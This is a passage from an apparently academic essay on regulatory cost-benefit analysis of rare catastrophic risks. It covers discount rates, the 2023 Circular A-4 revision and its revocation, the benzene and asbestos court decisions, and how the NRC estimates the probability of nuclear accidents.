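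If the true discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, a $1 trillion loss in a hundred years is worth either $370 billion or $52 billion today, for an average of $211 billion. Discounting at the average rate of 2% would give only $138 billion. The single rate that gives $211 billion is about 1.6%, and it falls further as the horizon lengthens, because the 3% case contributes less and less to the average. The economist Martin Weitzman developed this argument in the 1990s, and the declining schedule of rates in the 2023 revision is based on it.

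The 2023 version also dropped the 7% rate. If a rule displaced investment, OMB wanted agencies to multiply the affected costs or benefits by a factor between 1.0 and 1.2. In the example above, this adjustment would raise the cost of the precaution from $150 million to at most $180 million, whatever the date of the disaster. The 7% rate accounts for displaced investment by removing almost 97% of a benefit fifty years away. The adjustment seems clearly better for tail risks, since the money a company diverts from investment today has no special connection to the size of a disaster in 2076.

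### Uncertain and speculative harms

Agencies often leave out effects they can't measure. In the 2023 version, OMB explained more bluntly than in the 2003 version why they shouldn't. It wrote that even for highly uncertain effects, the available evidence often supports an estimate that is more accurate than assuming the effect is zero. An agency with a rough probability of 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented disaster could have cited that passage to justify including the disaster in its analysis.

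The industry could have cited the end of the same paragraph, where OMB told agencies to be "particularly careful when interpreting effects that are highly speculative". OMB did not distinguish there between highly uncertain and highly speculative effects, and a disaster that has never happened could be either. It would help the agency to show the steps that lead to the disaster and find evidence for some of them, such as the failure rate of a particular safeguard. If its whole case is a survey of experts' hunches, calling the effect speculative seems fair.

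Both versions discourage agencies from relying on the worst case. An agency that reports only the $1 trillion loss has not provided the expected value, which readers need to compare with the rule's cost. Agencies should instead estimate a probability distribution where they can, using expert judgment to fill gaps, and report a central estimate along with the range. Both versions mention the mean and the median as possible central estimates, but the two can differ greatly for tail risks.

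Suppose that four of ten experts put the yearly probability of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and six put it at 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 10,000, so a rule that halves the risk of a $1 trillion loss is worth $50 million a year. The mean is 4.6 in 10,000, which makes the same rule worth $230 million a year, enough to justify a yearly cost of $200 million. The mean is the right figure for an expected-value calculation because the benefit is proportional to the probability. Viscusi also recommends the mean, but to stop agencies from exaggerating risks by using an upper bound. For a tail risk, using the mean mostly prevents agencies from ignoring a minority of experts who think the probability is high.

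The $1 billion threshold for formal probability analysis poorly suits tail risks. Even by the agency's figures, the $200 million rule has yearly benefits of only $500 million, so it falls below the threshold although almost everything about it is uncertain. The 2023 version partly fixed this. For rules with yearly costs or benefits between $200 million and $1 billion, OMB recommended suitably rigorous methods and noted that more rigorous ones help most when uncertainty is substantial and net benefits are close to zero. It also suggested looking for "switch points", the values at which a rule stops being worthwhile. In the example, the switch point is a starting probability of 1 in 2,500.

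If the science can't support probabilities, both versions of Circular A-4 allow an agency to present scenarios without them. This is honest, but it leaves the agency without an expected value, and an opponent will ask how it concluded that the benefits justify the costs.

The 2003 version also warns that the value of a statistical life doesn't apply to very large reductions in an individual's risk. This excludes people who already face a high chance of death, but it doesn't obviously exclude a remote catastrophe, because a disaster can threaten everyone while each person's yearly risk remains tiny. Suppose a rule removed a 1-in-2-million yearly chance of a disaster that would kill all 340 million Americans. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, the rule would be worth about $7 a year to each person and $2.4 billion a year in total. Each person's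 risk reduction is within the range that the figure was designed for, but the total omits any extra value that people place on preventing everyone from dying at once.

The Legal Priorities Project, a research group now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), was among those who wanted federal cost-benefit guidance to address catastrophic risk directly. The 2023 revision contained useful general provisions, but none of its sixteen sections is about catastrophes. The section on discounting mentions "sufficiently catastrophic risks", but as a reason to discount the future, presumably because the people who would enjoy a distant benefit may not exist. OMB also noted that it is hard to find out what people would pay to avoid risks that are unprecedented or fall mainly on future generations, but it did not offer a solution.

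### Risk aversion and certainty equivalents

Most people would rather lose $1,000 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $100,000, although the expected loss is the same. This risk aversion is why people buy insurance that costs more than its expected payout. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person values as much as the gamble. If a homeowner would pay at most $1,500 to avoid that 1% chance, the certainty equivalent is a $1,500 loss, or 1.5 times the expected loss.

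Under the 2003 version, agencies should normally assume that society is risk neutral, which means using the expected value with no adjustment. An agency may assume something else if it explains why. The 2023 version asked agencies to account for risk aversion where it was practicable and made a difference, and provided a formula for doing so. If a person has a probability *p* of keeping only a fraction *α* of a year's income, the formula multiplies the expected loss by

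([p × α^(1−ε) + (1 − p)]^(1/(1−ε)) − 1) ÷ (pα − p).

The elasticity *ε* determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. At OMB's default of 1.4, a 1% chance of losing half of one's income counts for 1.6 times its expected value. The multiplier is 4.1 for a 1% chance of losing 90% and about 12 for a 1% chance of losing 99%, and it approaches 100 as the loss approaches 100%.

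That last number is a reason to distrust the formula for extreme losses. A multiplier of 100 on a 1% chance of ruin means that a person would give up all their income to avoid the risk, which nobody does. With a probability of 1 in 2,000, the multiplier's limit would be 2,000, so an agency could justify almost any expense by assuming a sufficiently complete loss. OMB noted that estimates of risk aversion vary and allowed agencies to use other methods. The formula seems reasonable for heavy losses that leave people with some income.

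Risk aversion makes little difference to the $200 million rule if everyone shares the loss. A $1 trillion disaster would cost about 3% of a year's national output, and a 3% loss for each person has a multiplier of about 1.02. In his review of the 2023 draft, Viscusi made the general point that risk neutrality is appropriate when losses are spread broadly across the population.

Disaster losses are rarely spread evenly. If the same $1 trillion loss fell on about 13 million people who each lost 90% of a year's income, the multiplier would be about 4.2. The rule's yearly benefit would rise from $500 million to $2.1 billion using the agency's estimate of the probability, and from $50 million to $210 million using the industry's. The benefit would then exceed the rule's $200 million cost even with the industry's estimate. An agency would need evidence that the losses would be this concentrated,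 and that insurance or government aid wouldn't spread them.

The 2023 version also warned agencies against using a higher discount rate as a shortcut to account for risk. A higher rate makes sense for an investment that pays off when the economy is doing well, but a precaution against disaster pays off when things are going badly. That makes the precaution more valuable, so any adjustment should lower the rate. OMB gave pandemic preparedness as a possible example.

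### When waiting has a value

An agency that isn't sure how dangerous something is can wait and learn more. The ability to decide later has value, and economists call it a real option, by analogy with financial options. Under the 2003 version, agencies are to count this value as a cost of acting immediately if waiting would reduce uncertainty and some of the rule's costs are irreversible, such as money spent on a plant that a company couldn't resell. Agencies must also analyze the harm that delay could do.

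Suppose the agency thinks its own estimate of 1 in 1,000 and the industry's 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right, and a one-year study would settle the question. Adopting the $200 million rule now has an expected net benefit of $75 million in the first year, while waiting has none. From the second year on, both approaches have the same expected net benefit of $150 million a year, because the agency would keep or adopt the rule only if the study justified it. Acting now is therefore better by $75 million, as long as the agency can repeal the rule and companies can then avoid the remaining costs. If companies had to spend several years' costs at the start, waiting could easily be better.

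The example depends on the study. Without it, waiting to see whether the disaster happens would teach the agency almost nothing, so an industry that asks for delay should have to say what anyone would learn in the meantime.

Irreversible harm also weakens the case for waiting. The 2003 version's main example of irreversibility is the sunk cost of complying with a rule. In 2023 OMB put more emphasis on irreversible damage, such as the loss of a species, and noted that delaying a rule that prevents such damage can be especially harmful. Irreversible damage matters more than sunk costs for catastrophes, since a government can repeal an unnecessary rule but can't undo a disaster. It still doesn't justify every precaution, because a disaster may be so unlikely that the chance of regretting the delay is negligible.

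### The dispute over the 2023 revision

OMB published its draft revision on April 6, 2023, under an order by President Biden on modernizing regulatory review. In their paper *Circular A-4*, Hay and Xie (2023) compared the 91-page draft with the 2003 text and found revised guidance on nearly every major topic, including the scope of analysis and the distribution of costs and benefits. OMB took public comments on the draft and invited eight outside experts to review it.

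The best argument for the new discount rate was that OMB had mostly updated the old calculation. The 3% rate was based on the average return on ten-year government bonds, after inflation, over thirty years. The same average for 1993 to 2022 was 1.7%, using a better measure of returns for the years when inflation-protected bonds existed. In the final version, OMB added 0.3 percentage points to match a different inflation index, bringing the rate to 2%. An agency that kept using 3% would have been relying on interest rates from the 1970s and 1980s.

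Viscusi, one of the eight reviewers, published his comments with later reflections as *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025). He preferred a 2% discount rate to the draft's 1.7%, but wanted agencies to report results at 3% as well, because he suspected that Federal Reserve policy had held interest rates down and that this wouldn't last. The second rate would also make new analyses comparable with old ones. In their comments, Susan Dudley and John Graham, who both headed OIRA under Republican presidents, also supported using several rates, and Graham's group proposed 3% and 5%.

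These objections are moderate. At a 3% discount rate, a $1 trillion loss in fifty years is still worth $228 billion today, nearly seven times its value at 7%. Reporting results at both 2% and 3% would have weakened the case for a tail-risk rule only slightly, and it might have made the guidance harder for a later administration to discard.

Viscusi objected much more strongly to a provision that has little to do with tail risks. The 2023 version allowed agencies to give more weight to costs and benefits for people with low incomes, using the same elasticity of 1.4 as the risk formula. A dollar would count 2.6 times as much for a group with half the median income as for one at the median, and 0.4 times as much for a group with twice the median. Viscusi called the weights arbitrary and argued that they would divert cost-benefit analysis from testing efficiency. He pointed out that agencies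 already favor poorer people by valuing everyone's risk of death equally, although richer people would pay more to reduce theirs. The 2023 version accounted for this by exempting deaths from the weights.

According to Viscusi, OMB made few changes in response to the reviewers, and the only important one was raising the discount rate from 1.7% to 2%. He thought that any Republican administration would have revoked the document because it made rules easier to justify, and that a centrist Democratic administration would probably have revoked it too because of the distributional weights. If he is right, the provisions on uncertainty and risk aversion were revoked because of a dispute over other matters. He had criticized the draft for mentioning alternatives to expected-utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, but he agreed that risk aversion is a legitimate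 concern when individuals face large losses.

### Executive Order 14192 and what followed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, printed in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), on January 31, 2025. Section 6(b) directed the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4, with all its appendices, and reinstate the 2003 version. The order doesn't criticize the discount rate or any other provision of the 2023 version. OMB's list of memoranda dates the change to February 12.

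The 2023 revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Agencies finalized rules under it for about six weeks before the 2025 reversal, so there was little time for anyone to challenge an analysis based on it in court.

On April 8, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94, a companion circular on federal programs and the original source of the 7% rate. In March, OMB (2026) updated some of that circular's rates for purposes such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* confirms that these rates don't apply to regulatory analysis. OMB issued no further memorandum on Circular A-4 through June 2026, so agencies were still using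 3% and 7%.

Some critics think the reversal was unlawful. In *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, EDGI, a group that monitors environmental data, cites the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which calls for independent peer review of OMB's guidelines. The argument looks hard to win because the 2003 version went through its own public comment and peer review before OMB first issued it.

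The order's other provisions may affect a new safety rule more than the discount rate does. An agency proposing a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal and offset the new rule's costs with savings from those repeals. In fiscal year 2025, each agency had to keep the total cost of its new and repealed rules significantly below zero. From 2026 on, OMB gives each agency a yearly cost allowance, which can be positive or negative.

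The cap counts only costs, so a rule that costs $200 million needs $200 million in savings whether it prevents $50 million or $500 million of expected damage. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) confirms that Executive Order 12866 remains in force and that benefits must still justify costs, including for repeals. A tail-risk rule must therefore pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and also fit within the cap. An agency with few existing rules would struggle to find ten to repeal, but a cabinet department counts as one agency, so a new office in a large department could use repeals from elsewhere in the department.

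The order exempts rules that relate to national or homeland security, but OMB reads the exemption narrowly. The cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For an ordinary binding rule, OIRA must also agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip public notice and comment, an exception that agencies mainly use in emergencies. An agency that has spent two years gathering evidence about a remote disaster would struggle to argue that it had no time for comments.

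The cap does not apply to regulations required by statute, so Congress could exempt a rule by requiring it. OMB defines a statutorily required rule as one that Congress has explicitly required within an explicit timeframe. A statute that merely authorized an agency to regulate "unreasonable risk" would not meet that definition. The head of OMB can also approve exceptions in writing.

OMB's October 2025 memorandum, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, shortened reviews of deregulatory actions, to a presumptive 28 days according to the National Law Review. OIRA also reasoned that many executive orders were meant to protect particular interests before agencies regulate and are often less relevant when agencies deregulate, so it let deregulating agencies streamline their compliance with those orders. Treating repeal differently from adoption makes little sense for tail risks. If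 adopting a rule removes a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of disaster, repealing it restores the same chance, and the agency needs just as much evidence to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Discount rates in court

Like Executive Order 12866, the 2025 order creates no rights enforceable in court, but a court can still examine the discount rate in an analysis the agency relied on.

*Judicial Review of Discount Rates Used in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1998) found that courts had developed no standard for reviewing agencies' choices of discount rate, even though different agencies used different rates and a single agency sometimes switched rates between rules without explanation. The legal scholars Sunstein and Rowell later described rates ranging from 3% at the Food and Drug Administration to 10% at the EPA, and noted that OMB's guidelines didn't bind the agencies.

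Viscusi (2023), in *The Social Discount Rate*, surveyed the cases and found that courts generally accept discounting at a rate above zero, for effects such as deaths and illnesses as well as for money. Litigation has not settled which rate to use, but courts often require an agency to justify its choice openly, on established scientific principles. They also expect agencies to treat costs and benefits consistently. When the EPA banned asbestos, the Fifth Circuit objected that the agency had discounted the costs but not the benefits.

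In his peer review, Viscusi concluded from these cases that an agency can't defend its discount rate simply by citing OMB, because a court will want economic evidence for it. He thought this would be a particular problem for special long-term rates. If he is right, an agency that relies on the 2003 version also needs its own defense of the rate it uses, especially if that rate is 7%. It would have to explain why the return on private investment is a sensible rate for discounting protection from a disaster fifty years away, when the rule's costs may fall mostly on consumers.

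The same reasoning gives agencies some freedom to depart from the Circular. The 2003 version permits a lower discount rate for later generations as an additional test, and lets an agency drop risk neutrality if it explains why. An agency could therefore present calculations close to those in the 2023 version, although OIRA would have to clear them. The departure alone shouldn't make the agency lose in court if it also reports the standard results and gives reasons for the difference.

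An agency that switches discount rates to repeal a rule has a harder task. If it used a 2% rate to value a precaution in 2024 and a 7% rate in 2026, it would have to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, under the approach Garland took in *Home Builders*. The new administration's preference might justify the ethical part of the choice, such as how much weight future generations deserve, but the agency would need evidence for the factual part, such as how much investment the rule displaces.

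## The benzene and asbestos cases: when courts rejected the risk figures

Even a rule with a well-defended discount rate will fail if a court rejects the agency's assessment of the danger. Courts rejected such assessments in two cases about substances known to be deadly. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene in workplace air because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had never found that existing exposure posed a significant risk to workers. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down a ban on asbestos, largely because the EPA's comparison of lives saved with money spent was incomplete.

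### Benzene and the significant-risk threshold

Gasoline contains benzene, and manufacturers use it to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. Heavy exposure causes leukemia. OSHA had capped workers' average exposure at 10 parts per million of air since 1971, and in 1978 it cut the cap to 1 part per million. It expected employers to pay about $266 million for equipment, $187 million to $205 million in first-year operating costs, and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result.

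OSHA had very little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with 0.2 expected at the normal rate, and the three men had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 parts per million. But Dow's researchers didn't regard this as proof, because the three had probably handled other carcinogens and no workers with much heavier exposure had died of leukemia. OSHA said it could not estimate how many cancers the lower cap would prevent. It relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and so to choose the lowest cap that companies could achieve.

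In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Court rejected this approach by five votes to four. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk before it could ask what the industry could afford. Otherwise, Stevens warned, it could impose huge costs on users of thousands of suspect chemicals for almost no benefit. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the plurality had invented this threshold and left workers to bear the burden of scientific uncertainty.

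Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well want to reduce the risk. He left OSHA to decide, in the first instance, where to draw the line. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could use cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, but OSHA has since treated one in a thousand over a working life as a benchmark.

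OSHA could perhaps have met the test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had testified that the lower cap would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that adds up to 15 deaths, or a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each worker who stays in the job, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA dismissed the estimate as too low without finding that even this many deaths would be significant, and the Court would not make that finding for the agency.

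A finding that the risk was significant would not have made the cap worth its cost. On the industry's estimate, the $34 million in recurring yearly costs alone comes to about $100 million per death avoided, in 1978 dollars. The plurality did not decide whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. A year later, the cotton dust decision held that it did not have to.

OSHA still regulated carcinogens under the significant-risk threshold. In 1987, the agency readopted the 1-part-per-million benzene cap, this time with numerical risk estimates. When it tightened its workplace limit for asbestos, a court upheld its finding of significant risk, including the assumption that workers would be exposed for 45 years, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock*.

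### Individual risk and mass death

Stevens gives the odds for one person and, in the water example, for only one drink. If 340 million Americans each drank five glasses of water a day, and each glass carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, about 620 people would die every year. By comparison, the industry's witness estimated that the lower benzene cap would prevent one death every three years. Whether a risk looks significant therefore depends heavily on how many people and occasions the agency counts.

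Like the EPA's 1-in-1-million cancer threshold for power plants, Stevens's odds also leave out whether the deaths would come all at once. The following three risks, each measured over a 45-year working life, have the same expected number of deaths:

| | People at risk | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace carcinogen | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | Almost zero |
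| Toxic release that would kill a whole workforce | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 99.9% |
| National disaster that would kill 3 million people | 340 million | About 1 in 11 million | 30 | 99.999% |

An expected-value calculation would give the same result for the carcinogen, the toxic release and the national disaster. Stevens's contrast doesn't distinguish the first two either, but it makes the national disaster look almost negligible, because each person's risk from it is about 11,000 times smaller than one in a thousand.

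So we can infer little from the contrast about a small chance of mass death. Measuring risk per person suited OSHA's statute, which aims to ensure that "no employee" suffers serious harm. An agency with a duty to protect the public could reasonably measure significance by expected deaths, or give extra weight to the size of the disaster. The plurality's refusal to turn the threshold into "a mathematical straitjacket" supports allowing that choice. But Stevens wrote that the "mere possibility" of some worker facing some cancer risk could not justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The agency would still need evidence that the chance of the national disaster was about 1 in 100,000 and not far smaller.

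The burden of proof in the benzene opinion can conflict with an expected-value calculation. Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not", though the harm itself need not be likely. In the earlier example of ten experts, four put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and six put it at 1 in 10,000, for an average of 4.6 in 10,000. Suppose the agency trusts them equally and calls a risk significant if it exceeds 1 in 2,500 (4 in 10,000), the level above which the $200 million rule passes a cost-benefit test. The rule passes that test because the average is above the threshold. But the agency fails Stevens's test because there is only a 40% chance that the risk is above it.

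The agency can reduce this problem by defining the risk as the average of the credible estimates. It could also adopt the higher estimate as a cautious assumption. Stevens allowed such assumptions for carcinogens, under a statute that told OSHA to use the "best available evidence", but a court might not allow them for a disaster with no data.

### The asbestos ban and its price per life

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral whose dust causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen. In *Asbestos* (1989), the EPA ordered a staged ban on almost all asbestos products after ten years of work and a review of more than a hundred studies. It acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which let it regulate chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, and to cost $450 million to $800 million.

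On average, that is between about $2 million and $5 million per life, which was not obviously excessive. But the average combined cheap protections with very expensive ones. Judge Jerry Smith, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), went through the EPA's own figures product by product:

| Banned product | Deaths avoided | Cost | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
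| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | About 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Even without adjusting for inflation, the pipe and shingle bans cost three to seven times as much per life saved as the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation now uses as the value of a statistical life. Smith noted that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

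Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the ban would avoid, at a much lower cost per life. Smith was tempted to uphold that part of the ban, but engineers the EPA had hired doubted that asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos, and the EPA had not estimated how many people might die in the resulting crashes. The agency had also declined to assess the cancer risk from asbestos substitutes, such as the vinyl chloride in plastic pipe. Smith held that once a party offers credible evidence that a substitute is dangerous, the agency must consider that danger.

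A precaution against a remote disaster could fail for the same reason. The agency's figures give the $200 million rule a net benefit of $300 million a year. That benefit would disappear if the precautions themselves caused 22 deaths a year, valued at $14.2 million each.

Several of the asbestos figures had technical faults. The EPA discounted costs but not lives in some calculations, which made early spending hard to compare with lives saved later. When it did discount lives, it discounted from the date of exposure instead of the date of illness. At the EPA's rate of 3%, a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure should count for about 41% of one that appears immediately, but the EPA gave both the same weight.

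The EPA had also added new exposure estimates after the hearings closed. These estimates raised the number of lives the gasket ban was expected to save from about 7 to 32, and the industry had no chance to challenge them. An agency whose case depends on a probability should publish the method behind that probability before the comment period ends.

### Unquantified benefits as a "trump card"

The EPA had counted lives saved only until 2000, although a young worker exposed in 1989 could fall ill decades after that. It called the later lives unquantified benefits and then used them to defend measures like the pipe ban. Smith objected that such benefits were never meant to be a "trump card" that could justify any cost. They could decide a close case but could not justify a rule whose measured costs far exceeded its measured benefits.

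His objection was strongest because the EPA could have counted the later deaths fairly easily. He accepted that an agency may consider benefits that remain impossible to quantify after its best attempt. Reducing the chance of an unprecedented disaster may be such a benefit, but an agency would have to show that it had tried to quantify it.

Suppose the $200 million rule would also prevent $190 million a year in ordinary accidents, and the agency described the disaster without putting a number on it. Preventing the disaster could reasonably justify the remaining $10 million. If the accidents came to only $20 million, preventing the disaster would have to account for nine-tenths of the justification, and Smith's reasoning would count heavily against the rule. The agency would then be better off publishing a rough probability with a wide range than none.

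Other parts of the opinion are more favorable to tail-risk rules. To explain "unreasonable risk", Smith quoted an earlier decision that allowed an agency to regulate if the severity of an injury, "factored by the likelihood", offsets the regulation's harm. This test is very close to an expected-value test, although a footnote adds that the risk must be real and not speculative. Smith also let the EPA ban asbestos products that nobody had invented yet, even though the industry argued that no one could calculate their costs and benefits. The statute covered products that "will" present a risk, and companies could apply for exemptions.

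### The 2016 amendments and the 2024 ban

The outcome in 1991 depended heavily on the wording of the old Act. It required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measures that would adequately protect people, and it listed the options, from outright bans to warnings and recordkeeping. Smith read these options as ranked by burden. Before banning a product, the EPA had to calculate the costs and benefits of milder measures and show that they would not be enough, but it had compared the ban only with taking no further action.

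Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering cost and, if so, regulate it enough to remove that risk. It considers costs, as far as practicable, when it chooses among restrictions. The standard for the first decision therefore resembles the health-only standard in *Whitman*, and the balancing test that Smith quoted no longer applies to it. But rules must still have the support of "substantial evidence," which Smith considered a stricter test than ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. The EPA's late estimates and its neglect of dangerous substitutes would still be serious weaknesses.

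In March 2024 the EPA used the amended Act to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still imported. Chemical companies' trade associations challenged the ban as too strict, while unions and health groups challenged it as too weak. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). Judge Engelhardt held that none of the challengers had properly shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue. The ban stands as written, and Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that it is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal.

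The ruling doesn't show that the EPA's analysis was sound, because the court never examined it. Two months earlier, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the same court had vacated a 2024 rule that prohibited 40 of the 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride (Jones, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, 2026). The court found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence, and it also vacated the EPA's finding of unreasonable risk (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, 2026). The case was an unusual test because the EPA under President Trump chose not to defend some of the policies in the Biden-era rule (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule*, 2025). Even so, the decision shows that removing the "least burdensome" requirement did not protect chemical rules from close review.

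In a tail-risk dispute, a company that must pay for precautions may find it easier to establish standing than someone who thinks the precautions are too weak. The company can usually prove its injury by filing a sworn statement. The other person may face only a tiny chance of dying in a disaster, which a court may not accept as an imminent injury.

### Does strict review improve rules or paralyze agencies?

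Masur and Posner call *Corrosion Proof Fittings* and *Business Roundtable v. SEC* the two most vilified cases in administrative law, and defend both. Besides arguing generally that numerate judges should be allowed to check biased experts, they argue that cost-benefit analysis is a procedure with rules, and that courts routinely enforce procedural rules. The asbestos case supports this second argument, because a judge needs no training in toxicology to see that thirteen years is too short a period for a disease that takes decades to develop, or that a ban on asbestos brakes should take account of crashes.

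They also argue that strict review protects good rules from repeal. An agency that wants to repeal a rule must issue a new one, and a court should strike down the repeal if it would do more harm than good. This matters for tail risks because an administration can easily make a precaution look worthless by assigning the disaster a probability of zero.

Critics reply that such close review can stop an agency from acting. The EPA spent a decade on asbestos, one of the best-documented carcinogens, and still lost in court. It then completed no ban of an existing chemical under the same section of the Act until after the 2016 amendments. According to ADAO (2026), an asbestos victims' group that was among the challengers, the government's lawyer said at the 2026 oral argument over chrysotile that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical. Opponents can always,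 with little effort, raise another alternative to price or another substitute to study.

The long gap after 1991 is good evidence for the critics, but the court wasn't the only cause. The statute required the comparison with milder measures, and Smith indicated that a properly supported ban on asbestos brakes for new cars might survive, so the EPA could have tried again with that narrower ban. Rothschild (2024) also describes how the White House budget office interfered and fought with the EPA over the cost-benefit analysis, so some of the trouble began well before the case reached a judge.

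The critics' argument is stronger for tail risks than it was for asbestos. Masur and Posner value numerical predictions, even ones not much better than guesswork, partly because people can check them later and learn from the mistakes. Nobody can check a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 that way within a working lifetime. Also, if a court strikes down a worthwhile precaution, the public remains exposed to the risk, and the agency may decide not to try again.

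Courts can still apply the asbestos decision strictly to the choices that an agency controls, such as the time horizon, the alternatives it considers and the side effects it counts. They should be more lenient about the estimated probability of a disaster, provided that the agency explains where the estimate came from and how far it could be wrong. The EPA could estimate brake-lining deaths from measured exposures and past cancers. If courts demanded evidence of the same quality for a disaster that has never happened, no agency could regulate it until it had happened.

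## Nuclear accidents: multiplying probability by consequence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has estimated the probability of accidents that have happened only a few times anywhere since the 1970s. Its staff multiply the expected frequency of an accident by the harm it would do, then compare the result with the cost of prevention. No other federal agency has applied expected-value reasoning to rare disasters for as long.

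### How the NRC estimates a rare accident

Engineers can't find the frequency of large radiation releases by counting them, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps they can study separately. They begin with an event that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire or an earthquake. They then trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and estimate each system's chance of failure partly from the record of its pumps, valves and generators. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that accident, and adding up the paths gives the total.

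The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* estimates how often core damage would occur at 61 American reactors. The average is about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), which would mean one damaged core every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The average for a large radioactive release before emergency measures take effect is about 4 in a million per reactor-year.

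These estimates are better than experts' hunches because many of the inputs come from equipment with a long operating history. Developers of frontier AI models lack such a history. But engineers can miss a path to an accident, or treat failures as independent when one event could cause them all. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami that followed an earthquake disabled most of the plant's backup power.

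To price the harm, the NRC uses the person-rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, about three times what an American receives from natural sources in a year. If 1,000 people each receive one rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem. For a precaution that makes an accident less harmful, the health benefit is

yearly benefit = accident frequency × dose avoided per accident × price per person-rem.

The NRC staff put a dollar value on the radiation dose avoided, add the property damage avoided, and discount the total over the plant's remaining life. From 1995 to 2022, they valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000.

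### When the NRC may consider cost

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and separately lets it order further measures to reduce danger. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on backfits, which are changes to plants it has already licensed. The rule required most backfits to increase safety substantially and justify their cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when deciding on backfits.

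In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Abner Mikva of the D.C. Circuit read the statute as having two tiers. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and impose it, without considering cost. For protection beyond that level, it may choose to consider costs, and may even apply a strict cost-benefit test. Mikva vacated the NRC's rule because the agency had planned to consider cost when it redefined adequate protection. The agency rewrote the rule, and the same court upheld the new version, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

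The Act therefore imposes a duty like the one in *Whitman* and grants discretion like that in *Entergy*. The NRC largely controls which applies because it decides how much protection is adequate. Mikva, quoting the benzene plurality on significant risk, said that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, but he gave the agency little other guidance. An agency with such a statute could classify a tail-risk precaution as necessary for adequate protection and so avoid cost-benefit analysis. It would have to do so because the public needed the protection, not because the precaution had failed a cost-benefit test.

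The Union of Concerned Scientists also argued that the rule encouraged the NRC to rely too heavily on probabilistic risk assessment. Mikva had already vacated the rule, so he didn't decide that question.

### Spent fuel: a small chance of moving millions of people

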